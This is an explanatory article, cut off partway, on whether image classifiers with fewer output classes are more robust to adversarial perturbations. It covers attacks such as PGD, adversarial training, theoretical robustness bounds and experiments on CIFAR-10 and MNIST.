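# Do classifiers with fewer output classes resist adversarial perturbations better, and does splitting a multiclass model into binary ones help?

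## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2013 two groups of researchers independently found ways to make such programs assign the wrong class by changing the picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. These changes are called adversarial perturbations, and a classifier is robust to the extent that they fail. Researchers have looked for the sources of robustness in training methods, network size and data. The number of classes may also matter, in which case a network that only separates dogs from everything else might resist adversarial perturbations better than one that must also tell cats from airplanes.

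Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) made three claims in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*. The first is that a network with fewer output classes is harder to fool with adversarial perturbations. The second is that a multiclass model assembled from binary networks, one per class, is harder to fool than a single multiclass network of the same architecture. The third is that finer labels, such as "cat" and "airplane" instead of "not a dog", can raise accuracy on ordinary pictures while lowering it on attacked ones.

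Later work disputes the claim about finer labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) and *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) report that finer labels made the networks tested more robust. Even the gain on ordinary pictures is uncertain, since *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) found it only with small training sets.

### Scores, boundaries and distance

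A classifier with K classes computes K scores for each picture and predicts the class with the highest one. If the scores for dog, cat and airplane are 8, 5 and 0, the prediction is dog. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate per pixel value. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 coordinates each. A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness at a point as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, which is the distance to the nearest boundary.

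For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. Each class k has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and its score is $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. If the current prediction is dog, the distance to the boundary with class k is

$$\frac{f_{dog}(x) - f_k(x)}{\lVert w_{dog} - w_k \rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the lead the attacker has to close, and the denominator is how much that lead shrinks per unit of movement in the best direction for the attacker.

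Suppose pictures have only two coordinates, x₁ for how animal-like the object is and x₂ for how cat-like it is, with negative x₂ meaning dog-like. Let the dog score be 4x₁, the cat score 4x₁ + 3x₂, and the airplane score always 0. A dog picture at (2, −1) then gets the scores above, 8 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for airplane.

- Against cat, the lead is 3 and the weight difference has length 3, so the boundary is at distance 1.
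- Against airplane, the lead is 8 and the weight difference has length 4, so the boundary is at distance 2.

The robustness at this point is therefore 1, and the attacker's shortest route runs towards cat.

If we merge dog and cat into "animal" without changing the weights, changing the prediction from dog to cat no longer counts as an error. The nearest boundary is then the one with airplane, and the distance doubles to 2. If we instead merge cat and airplane into "not dog", the distance stays at 1 because the boundary with cat still matters. With fixed weights, merging can never bring the nearest boundary closer, and it helps a particular picture only if it removes the boundary that was nearest.

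Some of the apparent benefit of fewer classes comes from a change in what counts as an error. Qian and colleagues allow for this when they compare a dog/cat/airplane network with a dog/not-dog network. They count an attack on the three-class network as successful only if it changes a dog's label to something else or gets a cat or airplane labeled as a dog. Any remaining advantage must come from training having put the dog boundary in a different place, and only experiments can show whether that happens.

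Real networks have curved boundaries and no such formula. DeepFool, the algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, approximates the network by a linear classifier around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. It usually finds a short perturbation, but not necessarily the shortest.

### Budgets and accuracy

An attacker without limits could replace a photograph of a dog with one of an airplane, so every test limits the size of the perturbation. This limit is written ε (epsilon). The l2 norm measures the overall length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that, on a scale from 0 to 1, turning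 one greyscale pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size 1 in either norm. The two norms give different sizes when the attacker spreads the change over many pixels.

The usual limits on perturbation size for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity. Changing every pixel value by the full l-infinity limit, about 3% of the pixel range, produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual l2 limit.

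Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test pictures the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, in the definition Li and colleagues use for their proofs, is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The dog at distance 1 counts toward robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 but not 1.5.

Nobody can try every perturbation on a large network, so in experiments robust accuracy means the share of pictures still classified correctly after the strongest attack the researchers tried. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and Carlini and Wagner warn that the bound may be useless if the attack is weak.

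*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. At the 8/255 budget, they average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best classifier without adversarial training reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

### Attacks, and training against them

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Few real attackers know that much, but the US standards agency NIST (2025) recommends assuming they do, to test the model against the worst case. A targeted attack tries to make the model predict one chosen wrong class, such as "airplane" for a photo of a dog, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that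 an ideal untargeted attack on K classes amounts to trying a targeted attack on each of the K − 1 wrong classes and keeping the best. With two classes, the attacker has only one target to try.

The most common white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. From a random starting point near the original picture x, the attacker repeats the step

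$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

θ stands for the network's weights and α for the step size. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. This l-infinity version uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The l2 version uses the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

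The same attack is the core of the best-established defence. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unperturbed pictures. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, looks for weights that make the loss small after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

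$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network at each training step, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Qian and colleagues use ten PGD steps per update.

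Two other common attacks are Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest successful perturbation by minimising the perturbation's length plus a weighted penalty that pushes a wrong class's score above the correct one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another gradient-based attack, and one that needs only the model's outputs. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 models. Qian and colleagues rely on PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

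PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its predictions, but it makes the probability of the top class round to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking, where adversarial perturbations exist but the gradients don't help locate them. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence.

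The number of classes can distort measurements of robustness. Robey and colleagues show that an attack that maximises cross-entropy loss may miss a perturbation that would change the prediction. For example, one perturbation of a dog image might lead a ten-class network to give dog a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The loss is about 2.2, but the network still predicts dog. Another perturbation might give dog 0.49 and cat 0.51. The loss is only about 0.7, but the network now predicts cat. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first perturbation, which fails. This cannot happen with two classes, because the perturbation with the highest loss is also the one that most favours the wrong class. Cross-entropy attacks may therefore overstate the robustness of networks with many classes, which would hide an advantage of having fewer.

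### What "fewer classes" can mean

Researchers have tested "fewer output classes" in at least three ways, which can lead to different answers. Each can be applied to a dataset of dogs, cats and airplanes.

One procedure drops a class along with its pictures, for example by discarding the airplanes and training only on dogs and cats. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) did this with nested subsets of three datasets, each subset adding classes to the one before. Dropping a class also shrinks the training set, so *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also ran a version with the total held at 10,000 pictures. The result also depends on which class is dropped. In the linear example, dropping cat raises the dog's distance from 1 to 2, while dropping airplane leaves it at 1, though both leave two classes.

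Another procedure keeps every picture but merges labels before training, so that cats and airplanes are both labeled "not a dog". The network no longer has to separate cats from airplanes, and its boundary around the dogs may end up in a different place. Qian and colleagues build their simpler networks this way.

Another option is to train on all three labels and merge the predictions afterwards, counting either cat or airplane as "not a dog". Li and colleagues derive their robust two-class classifier this way, from a network with finer labels.

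The dispute over finer labels is about whether to merge classes before training or after it. Both procedures use the same pictures and end in the same test question, which matters because robust accuracies for different questions are hard to compare. For example, CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in its ten classes, so a program that always answers "not a dog" has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at any perturbation budget.

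The attack must also target the shared question. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, count an attack as successful only if it changes the coarse class, because they consider mistaking a pedestrian for a car far more dangerous than mistaking a car for a bus. Suppose the coarse question is "animal or airplane?" and the network has separate outputs for dog and cat. An ordinary untargeted attack pushes the dog at (2, −1) across the nearest boundary, so the network labels it a cat, and may use the whole budget doing so. That attack fails on the coarse question, even if the budget was large enough to reach airplane. A researcher who scores the finer network this way will overrate its robustness, so a fair test has to aim the attack at airplane from the start.

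## Why would more classes make a classifier easier to fool?

The usual intuition is that more classes create more boundaries, which give an attacker more chances to cross one. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* adds that the boundaries should become more complicated as the number of classes grows. Qian and colleagues also describe the opposite intuition, that finer labels give a network more information during training and might make it harder to fool. Part of the first intuition is true by definition and another part can be proved for idealised data, but neither establishes what happens in trained networks.

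### Merging the answers of a fixed classifier

In the linear example, merging classes never brought the nearest boundary closer. The same is true for any fixed classifier, regardless of the shape of its boundaries or the norm used to measure the perturbation.

To see why, take a picture x and let W be the set of points that the classifier labels differently from x. Let W′ be the set of points whose label still differs from that of x after merging. Two points with different merged labels must have had different original labels, so W′ is a subset of W, and

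$$\min_{x' \in W'} \lVert x' - x \rVert \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in W} \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

because removing points from a set cannot bring its nearest point closer. Robust accuracy cannot fall either. Every picture that survived all perturbations before the merger still does, and some errors, such as calling a cat an airplane, no longer count.

This argument is about scoring the same classifier in two ways. Training on merged labels produces a different classifier, which may get inputs wrong that the original gets right.

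### A ceiling that falls with the number of classes

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a limit on robustness that applies to every classifier, given some assumptions about how the images are generated.

They assume that a generator g turns a list z of d random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. Each number comes independently from a standard normal distribution. They also assume that the generator is smooth, so that a small change to z changes the picture only a little. Formally, there is an increasing function ω with

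$$\lVert g(z) - g(z') \rVert \le \omega(\lVert z - z' \rVert_2)$$

for all pairs of latent vectors. The robustness r(x) of a picture is the length of the shortest change that alters the prediction and leads to another picture the generator could have made. An attacker who may also use pictures outside the generator's range has more options, so any upper limit on r(x) also limits robustness to ordinary adversarial perturbations.

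Let $p_i$ be the share of pictures that the classifier assigns to class i, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The theorem is then

$$P(r(x) \le \eta) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\Phi\left(a_i + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\right) - \Phi(a_i)\right], \qquad a_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

The left side is the share of pictures that a perturbation of length η or less can push into another class.

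Each class occupies a region of the latent space, and an attacker can push out the pictures near its edge, so the most robust classifier is the one with the fewest pictures near the edges of its regions. On a flat surface, a circle has the shortest edge for a given area. For normally distributed points, the shape with the fewest points near its edge, for a given share of the points, is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a straight cut. The proof uses the precise form of this fact, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality: if a set holds a share Φ(a) of the points, then the set and everything within distance t of it together hold at least Φ(a + t). Fawzi and colleagues apply this to everything outside class i. Enlarging that set adds the pictures of class i that lie close to another class, and summing these over all classes gives the theorem.

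To isolate the effect of K, suppose that all classes have the same share 1/K and that ω(t) = t, so pictures are never further apart than their latent vectors. All the $a_i$ then equal the same number a, and the right side becomes K[Φ(a + η) − (1 − 1/K)]. The median robustness is at most the η at which this expression reaches one half, which gives

$$\text{median robustness} \;\le\; \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2K}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

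| Equal classes (K) | Distance a from the centre to the cut | Ceiling on median robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.20 |

The unit is one standard deviation of a latent number. Fawzi and colleagues use latent vectors of 100 numbers in their experiments. A vector of that size typically has a length of about 10, so the ceiling is about 7% of that length for two classes and under 4% for ten.

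Fawzi and colleagues also derive an upper bound on average robustness that falls to zero as the number of classes grows, but only logarithmically. Most of the drop comes with the first few classes. Going from 2 classes to 10 lowers the bound by 0.31, and going from 10 to 1,000 lowers it by only another 0.16.

The middle column of the table shows the source of the decline. The smaller a class's share, the further its cut must be from the centre. The normal distribution thins out faster at greater distances from the centre, so the points beyond a distant cut tend to lie closer to it.

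If the smoothness condition holds with equality, a two-class classifier can reach the ceiling in the table by cutting the latent space in half through its centre. Three or more half-spaces cannot fill a space without overlapping, so for larger K even the best classifier stays below its ceiling. In this idealised setting, the best two-class classifier is therefore more robust than any classifier with three or more equal classes. The table doesn't establish a similar result for four classes versus ten, because no classifier reaches either ceiling.

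Having two classes doesn't guarantee robustness, though. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) constructed a two-class task with pictures of a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They also brightened every pixel in the first class by a small amount $a$ and darkened every pixel in the second by the same amount. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by using the brightness. The most robust of the perfectly accurate linear classifiers has robustness $a\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the number of pixels, and this can be made arbitrarily small by reducing $a$.

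### When one class is much larger than the other

The table assumes equal classes, but "dog or not a dog" on CIFAR-10 is a question with shares of 10% and 90%. The theorem covers this case too. The two values of a are 1.28 and −1.28, and the ceiling on the median is the solution of

$$\Phi(\eta + 1.28) + \Phi(\eta - 1.28) = 1.5$$

which is about 1.29. This is almost twice the ceiling for two equal classes and more than three times the ceiling for ten.

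None of this increase applies to the dog pictures. The proof bounds each class separately, and the median for dogs is still at most 0.36, as with ten equal classes, because dogs make up 10% of the pictures in both cases. The median for the other pictures is at most 1.41, because there is no longer a boundary between cats and airplanes, and only the small dog region is left to reach.

A large majority class can therefore make a model look robust even if the minority class is as easy to attack as before. The program that always answers "not a dog" is the extreme case. If the test gives dogs and other pictures equal weight, the ceiling for the same 10/90 classifier falls from 1.29 to about 0.74, close to the 0.67 for two equal classes.

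Qian and colleagues test two models on the same imbalanced binary question, which removes the largest distortion, but the comparison can still favour the wrong model. Suppose one test picture in ten shows a dog. One model withstands attacks on 40% of dogs and 80% of other pictures, and another on 10% of dogs and 90% of the rest. The second has the higher overall robust accuracy, 82% against 76%, but if both classes count equally, the first scores higher, 60% against 50%. A network trained on the same mix of pictures could easily end up behaving like the second model. Binary results are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report the two classes separately or average them with equal weight.

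### When all classes can reach the same point

A simpler argument that extra classes do harm needs no generator. Suppose there are K equally likely classes, and the attacker's budget is large enough to move any picture to one common point, whatever its class. If the attacker always does this, the classifier receives the same input every time, so it must give the same answer or draw its answer from the same probabilities. It is then right at most 1/K of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

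Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and let the attacker change the two coordinates by up to 1 in total. The attacker can move all three classes to (0, 0), so the best possible robust accuracy is 1/3. If the third class is slightly further left, for example at (−1.001, 0), the attacker can no longer make it overlap with either of the others. The best possible robust accuracy then rises to 2/3, although there are still three classes.

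Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, turned this reasoning into a method for any finite set of pictures. Let $p_v$ be the weight of picture v, and $q_v$ the probability that the classifier still labels it correctly under the worst perturbation. The best possible robust accuracy is

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \text{ for every } e$$

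where each e is a set of pictures from different classes that the attacker can move to a common point. A set may consist of a single picture, which keeps every probability at or below 1.

If three equally likely pictures can all be perturbed to the same point, the best accuracy a classifier can guarantee is 1/3. If each pair shares a point but no point is common to all three, this rises to 1/2, because the classifier has only two candidates at each shared point and can choose between them at random. The same strategy guarantees at least 1/2 with any number of classes, as long as no more than two meet at any point. Extra classes can therefore lower the limit below 1/2 only where three or more meet.

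Dai and colleagues also cover unequal classes. If three classes of different sizes share a point, and no class is split, the best strategy is to always name the largest one, and robust accuracy equals its share of the data. Merging classes can therefore raise robust accuracy greatly without making the classifier any better at recognizing images. For example, ten equal classes that all share a point allow a robust accuracy of 10%. Merging nine of them raises this to 90%, because the classifier can name the merged class for every image.

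Dai and colleagues computed whether real pictures meet in this way, using the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measuring perturbations in the l2 norm. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible robust error is zero at budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, two and four times the usual budget. At a budget of 3.0, they found about 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples of pictures that an attacker could bring together, but including these did not change the lowest possible error they computed. Overlap between classes therefore cannot explain why networks fail on these pictures at the budgets researchers normally use.

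This is consistent with the upper bound on robustness in Fawzi and colleagues (2018). A finite set of pictures leaves gaps, and a boundary can run through them at a safe distance from every picture. The generator in their theorem fills those gaps with more pictures, and some of these must lie near the boundary.

### Bounds that seem to favour more classes

Two theoretical results appear to point the other way, with more classes making the attacker's job harder. Neither does so on inspection. (The theorems of Li and colleagues on feature averaging, which do favour finer labels, concern what training produces, not what is possible.)

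Fawzi and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier bound under which the probability of fooling the classifier falls as the number of classes rises. That bound comes from *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which compares the lengths of two perturbations that move a picture to the boundary. The first is the shortest in any direction, and the second is the shortest an attacker can make by combining m randomly chosen directions. For linear classifiers, and for others whose boundaries are flat enough, the second is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the first, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, noise in a single random direction (m = 1) would therefore have to be about 55 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation.

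The number of classes L affects only the certainty of this result. For linear classifiers, the result holds with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where δ is a small number that one can choose, though a smaller δ makes the estimate of the ratio less precise. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is 94% for two classes and 78% for ten. For a hundred classes the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The guaranteed probability falls because the proof adds up a chance of failure for each class. More classes therefore weaken a guarantee about the ratio of two distances, but the result allows any value for the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the distance that matters for adversarial perturbations.

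The other result is about how many pixels an attacker must change. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that changing about m + 1 pixels is enough to turn a picture of any class into any other class, where m is the number of classes. They measure a perturbation by the number of pixels it changes (the Hamming distance) and allow each pixel to take any value, however extreme.

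The argument applies to piecewise linear networks, which include most standard image classifiers. In these networks, the class scores are linear functions of the pixels within each of many small regions of input space. If the attacker changes only m pixels, the m scores within a region are linear functions of m adjustable numbers, and the resulting system of equations almost always has a solution. The attacker can therefore move the scores step by step along a path that ends at the scores of some picture in the target class. One additional pixel helps the attacker cross the boundaries between regions. The attacker can change these pixels repeatedly and by as much as needed without increasing the number of changed pixels.

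Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network with ten classes. Their algorithm found 11 pixels, out of 784, that could be changed to make the network classify a 7 as any other digit. It found no solution with 10 pixels.

Changing m + 1 pixels is enough to fool the network, but fewer may also be enough, so finer labels don't necessarily force the attacker to change more pixels or make the network more robust. Shamir and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, in which changing a single pixel altered the prediction for most test pictures.

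The growth with m also comes from the algorithm's goal, which is to reproduce all m scores of a picture in the target class. Most attackers only need the target's score to be the highest. We can therefore treat the network as having two outputs, the target's score and the highest of the others. This two-output network is still piecewise linear, so the same argument suggests that about three pixels are enough, however many classes there are.

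The result also does not carry over to the perturbation budgets used for CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues point out that their reasoning fails for the l2 norm, where many tiny changes to the same pixel can add up to a large one.

### How far trained networks are below the ceiling

If a dataset fits the assumptions of Fawzi and colleagues, no defence can exceed their upper bound on robustness, and a reported result above it would point to a measurement error. But trained networks are very far below the bound, so it doesn't determine which of two networks is more robust.

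Fawzi and colleagues used a generator trained on CIFAR-10 to estimate the ceiling on robustness. They found that a perturbation of 10% of a typical picture's length is enough to change any classifier's prediction for a quarter of the pictures. For a Wide ResNet with ordinary training, 0.02% was enough. Adversarial training raised this to 0.2%, a fiftieth of the ceiling. Some of the gap probably comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. In the latent space, where smoothness plays no role, the ceiling was 1.6% and the adversarially trained network reached 0.36%.

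Adversarial training thus made the network ten times as robust with the number of classes held at ten. Going from ten classes to two raises the theoretical ceiling on median robustness by a factor of less than two. Fawzi and colleagues write that their bound confirms experiments in which robustness falls as classes are added. The bound does predict that direction, but the networks are so far below it that it can hardly be what limits their robustness.

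Dai and colleagues found a similar gap on real pictures. They trained a large network to separate airplanes, birds and ships, with 1,000 pictures of each, using a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. At a budget where the best possible robust error was close to zero, the network could not get much below 0.6, compared with 0.67 for always answering "ship". The gap was much larger than earlier researchers had found for two classes, and they infer that current methods have more trouble fitting the training pictures when there are more classes.

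Extra classes may make a classifier easier to fool by making robust training harder, even when a robust classifier exists. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from comparing different papers' results on different pairs and triples of classes. A direct test would be to train networks that differ only in their number of classes.

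## Do models with fewer output classes measure as more robust?

The simplest way to vary the number of classes is to drop some of them, along with their pictures, and train a new network on the rest. Two groups did this with standard training, and both found that networks with fewer classes were harder to fool. Neither experiment shows that the number of classes was the cause, because other things, including the training pictures, also changed. Qian and colleagues controlled for this better by training every network on the same pictures.

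### Dropping classes

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Ke Sun, Zhanxing Zhu and Zhouchen Lin varied the number of classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, they trained a separate network for each n, using only the classes labelled 0 to n. They attacked the networks with several methods, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and measured the share of correctly classified images that the networks still classified correctly after the attack. This share fell as n rose on all three datasets, with some random fluctuation.

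Counting only the correctly classified pictures is the same as dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy. For example, a network with 50% robust accuracy and 80% clean accuracy scores 62.5%. Dividing by clean accuracy raises the scores of less accurate networks more, and networks with more classes are usually less accurate. The scoring rule therefore cannot explain the decline, and probably understates it.

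Honglin Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained nine MNIST networks on sets of digits ranging from just 0 and 1 to all ten. They chose MNIST because a network can reach about the same clean accuracy on ten digits as on two, which is not true of most datasets. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is much weaker than PGD because it takes a single step, as large as the budget allows, while PGD takes repeated steps.

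Honglin Li and colleagues chose the weak attack because a strong one might have hidden the differences between the networks. Robustness fell as they added digit classes.

With a weak attack, part of the measured gap could arise because random guesses are right more often when there are fewer classes. If one large step scrambles a picture so badly that the network does little better than guess, a two-class network is still right about half the time, and a ten-class network about a tenth of the time. This objection applies less to the Carlini-Wagner results of Sun and colleagues.

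The amount of training data is another possible explanation. On CIFAR-10, a two-class network in the nested design trains on 10,000 pictures and a ten-class network on 50,000. In the same study, Sun and colleagues added training pictures without changing the number of classes. Robustness under standard training first fell, and rose again only once the training set was large. The turning point came later on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The extra pictures may therefore explain some of the drop in robustness they saw with more classes.

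The version of the MNIST study with a fixed total of 10,000 pictures partly answers this. Honglin Li and colleagues found that robustness again fell as the number of digits rose. But with the total fixed, the two-digit network is trained on 5,000 examples of each digit and the ten-digit network on only 1,000. An experiment that drops classes can't hold both the total and the number per class constant. This is a serious limitation if Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, are right that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Still, since the trend appeared whether the total or the number per class was fixed, data quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation on MNIST.

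Comparisons between entire datasets are even harder to interpret. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) attacked twelve networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. They used black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees the network's outputs but not its weights. One attack, SimBA, needed more noise on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, as we would expect if fewer classes made networks more robust. Two others, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, needed less. ImageNet images are also larger than CIFAR images (224 by 224 pixels versus 32 by 32), and Juraev and colleagues think this explains the HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack results. The effect of image size cannot be separated from that of class count in their data.

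### Close classes and distant ones

Adding classes in a fixed order also changes how similar the classes are. The smallest MNIST subset contains 0 and 1, which look very different, while the easily confused 4 and 9 appear together only in the full set. The smallest CIFAR-10 subset contains airplanes and automobiles, and cats and dogs appear together only once there are six classes.

The size of this effect can be estimated from a network whose number of classes never changes. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained a ten-class CIFAR-10 network adversarially and measured its robust accuracy under PGD for each class separately. The results ranged from 25% for cats to 72% for automobiles. Averaging them over the first two classes, then the first four, and so on, imitates the nested design without changing the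 network:

| Pictures scored | Robust accuracy of the same ten-class network |
|---|---|
| Airplane, automobile | 68% |
| The above, bird, cat | 50% |
| The above, deer, dog | 46% |
| The above, frog, horse | 49% |
| The above, ship, truck | 52% |

The figure drops by 22 points between two classes and six, although the network has ten classes throughout. Sun and colleagues used standard training, so the numbers would be different for their networks. But a nested experiment that uses only one order of classes could show a sharp early decline even if the number of classes had no effect.

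Tian and colleagues also attacked the 1,000 cat pictures in the test set, this time on a network trained with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier. The network still labelled 262 of them correctly. It labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer, but only 97 across the four vehicle classes. The decision boundary nearest to a cat picture is usually with another animal class, so removing trucks from the dataset would do little to protect most cat pictures from attack.

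In another experiment, Tian and colleagues took 200 cat pictures that an attack had made a network misclassify as dogs. They deleted the dog class from the training set, retrained the network and attacked the same pictures again. The attack now failed on 119 of them. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of these failures. Even so, the result suggests that for many pictures the attack can reach only one wrong class within its perturbation budget, and that dropping a class helps mainly the classes close to it.

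Researchers can also hold the number of classes fixed and vary only how close they are. Honglin Li and colleagues built three datasets with 11 classes each, with 1,000 training pictures per class, and trained a network on each:

- In the "style" dataset, the classes are photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs. Two pictures in the same style can differ more than two versions of the same photograph.
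- The "content" dataset has 11 ordinary ImageNet classes, which they chose so that clean accuracy would be similar to that on the style dataset.
- In the "band" dataset, the pictures are random noise, and each class has its own range of pixel values, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47.

Under FGSM, the style network was the least robust and the band network the most. The networks rank in the same order by the average distance between pictures of different classes divided by the average distance between pictures of the same class. Robustness fell when the bands were made to overlap.

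The band dataset is artificial, but it shows that the number of classes need not matter much. Neighbouring bands differ in average brightness by about 24 levels out of 255. A classifier that uses only average brightness can put each boundary halfway between neighbouring bands, so an attacker must change the average by about 12 levels. No perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 can do this, even with 11 classes.

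Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, did a comparable experiment with real photographs. They wanted a number for how "fine-grained" a dataset is, meaning how close its classes lie to each other. Their preferred measure represents each class by its most central picture. For every picture i, it ranks the classes by the distance to their central pictures and records the rank $R_i$ of the correct class. With n pictures and k classes, the measure is

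$$1 - \frac{k}{n(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{R_i}\right)$$

The measure equals 1 if every picture is closest to the centre of its own class, and it falls as other classes come closer. It uses distances between the pictures' features, the numbers that a network computes just before its output layer.

They then selected three sets of 50 species from a dataset of 200 bird species. One set had species that look alike, one had species that look very different, and one was random. They fine-tuned a network on each set and used DeepFool to estimate the shortest perturbation that would change each prediction. On average, its length was 0.95% of the picture's length for the similar species, 1.59% for the random ones and 2.16% for the dissimilar ones.

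The choice of species changed the required perturbation by a factor of 2.3 while the number of classes stayed at 50. Going from ten classes to two raises Fawzi and colleagues' theoretical ceiling by a factor of less than two. The factor of 2.3 may be somewhat inflated, because Cui and colleagues measured closeness with the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then attacked fine-tuned copies of the same network, so they had in effect picked species that it already kept far apart.

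### Nine networks and one question

Qian and colleagues avoided most of these problems by merging classes instead of dropping them. Each run starts with the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a random order. Class 1 is the target, and every network is tested on whether it can tell if a picture belongs to that class.

The network they call MODEL[j] has j labels. It keeps classes 1 to j − 1 separate and merges all the remaining ones into a single class called "other". If the order begins with dog, cat and airplane, the networks have these labels:

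| Number of labels | Labels during training | Original classes inside "other" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | dog, other | 9 |
| 3 | dog, cat, other | 8 |
| 4 | dog, cat, airplane, other | 7 |
| 10 | all ten classes | 1 |

Each order of the classes gives nine networks, with two to ten labels. Qian and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random orders, for 180 networks in total, and averaged the results for each number of labels. The random orders prevent easy classes from always coming first. All the networks train on the same pictures, so the total number of pictures and the number per original class stay constant.

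The networks are all ResNet-18s, a common medium-sized architecture, and Qian and colleagues trained them adversarially for 80 epochs, or passes through the training set. The l2 budget was 0.5. The share of perturbed pictures in each batch grew gradually, following the formula

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{80}\right)$$

where t is the epoch. The share is zero at the start, one half after 40 epochs and one at the end.

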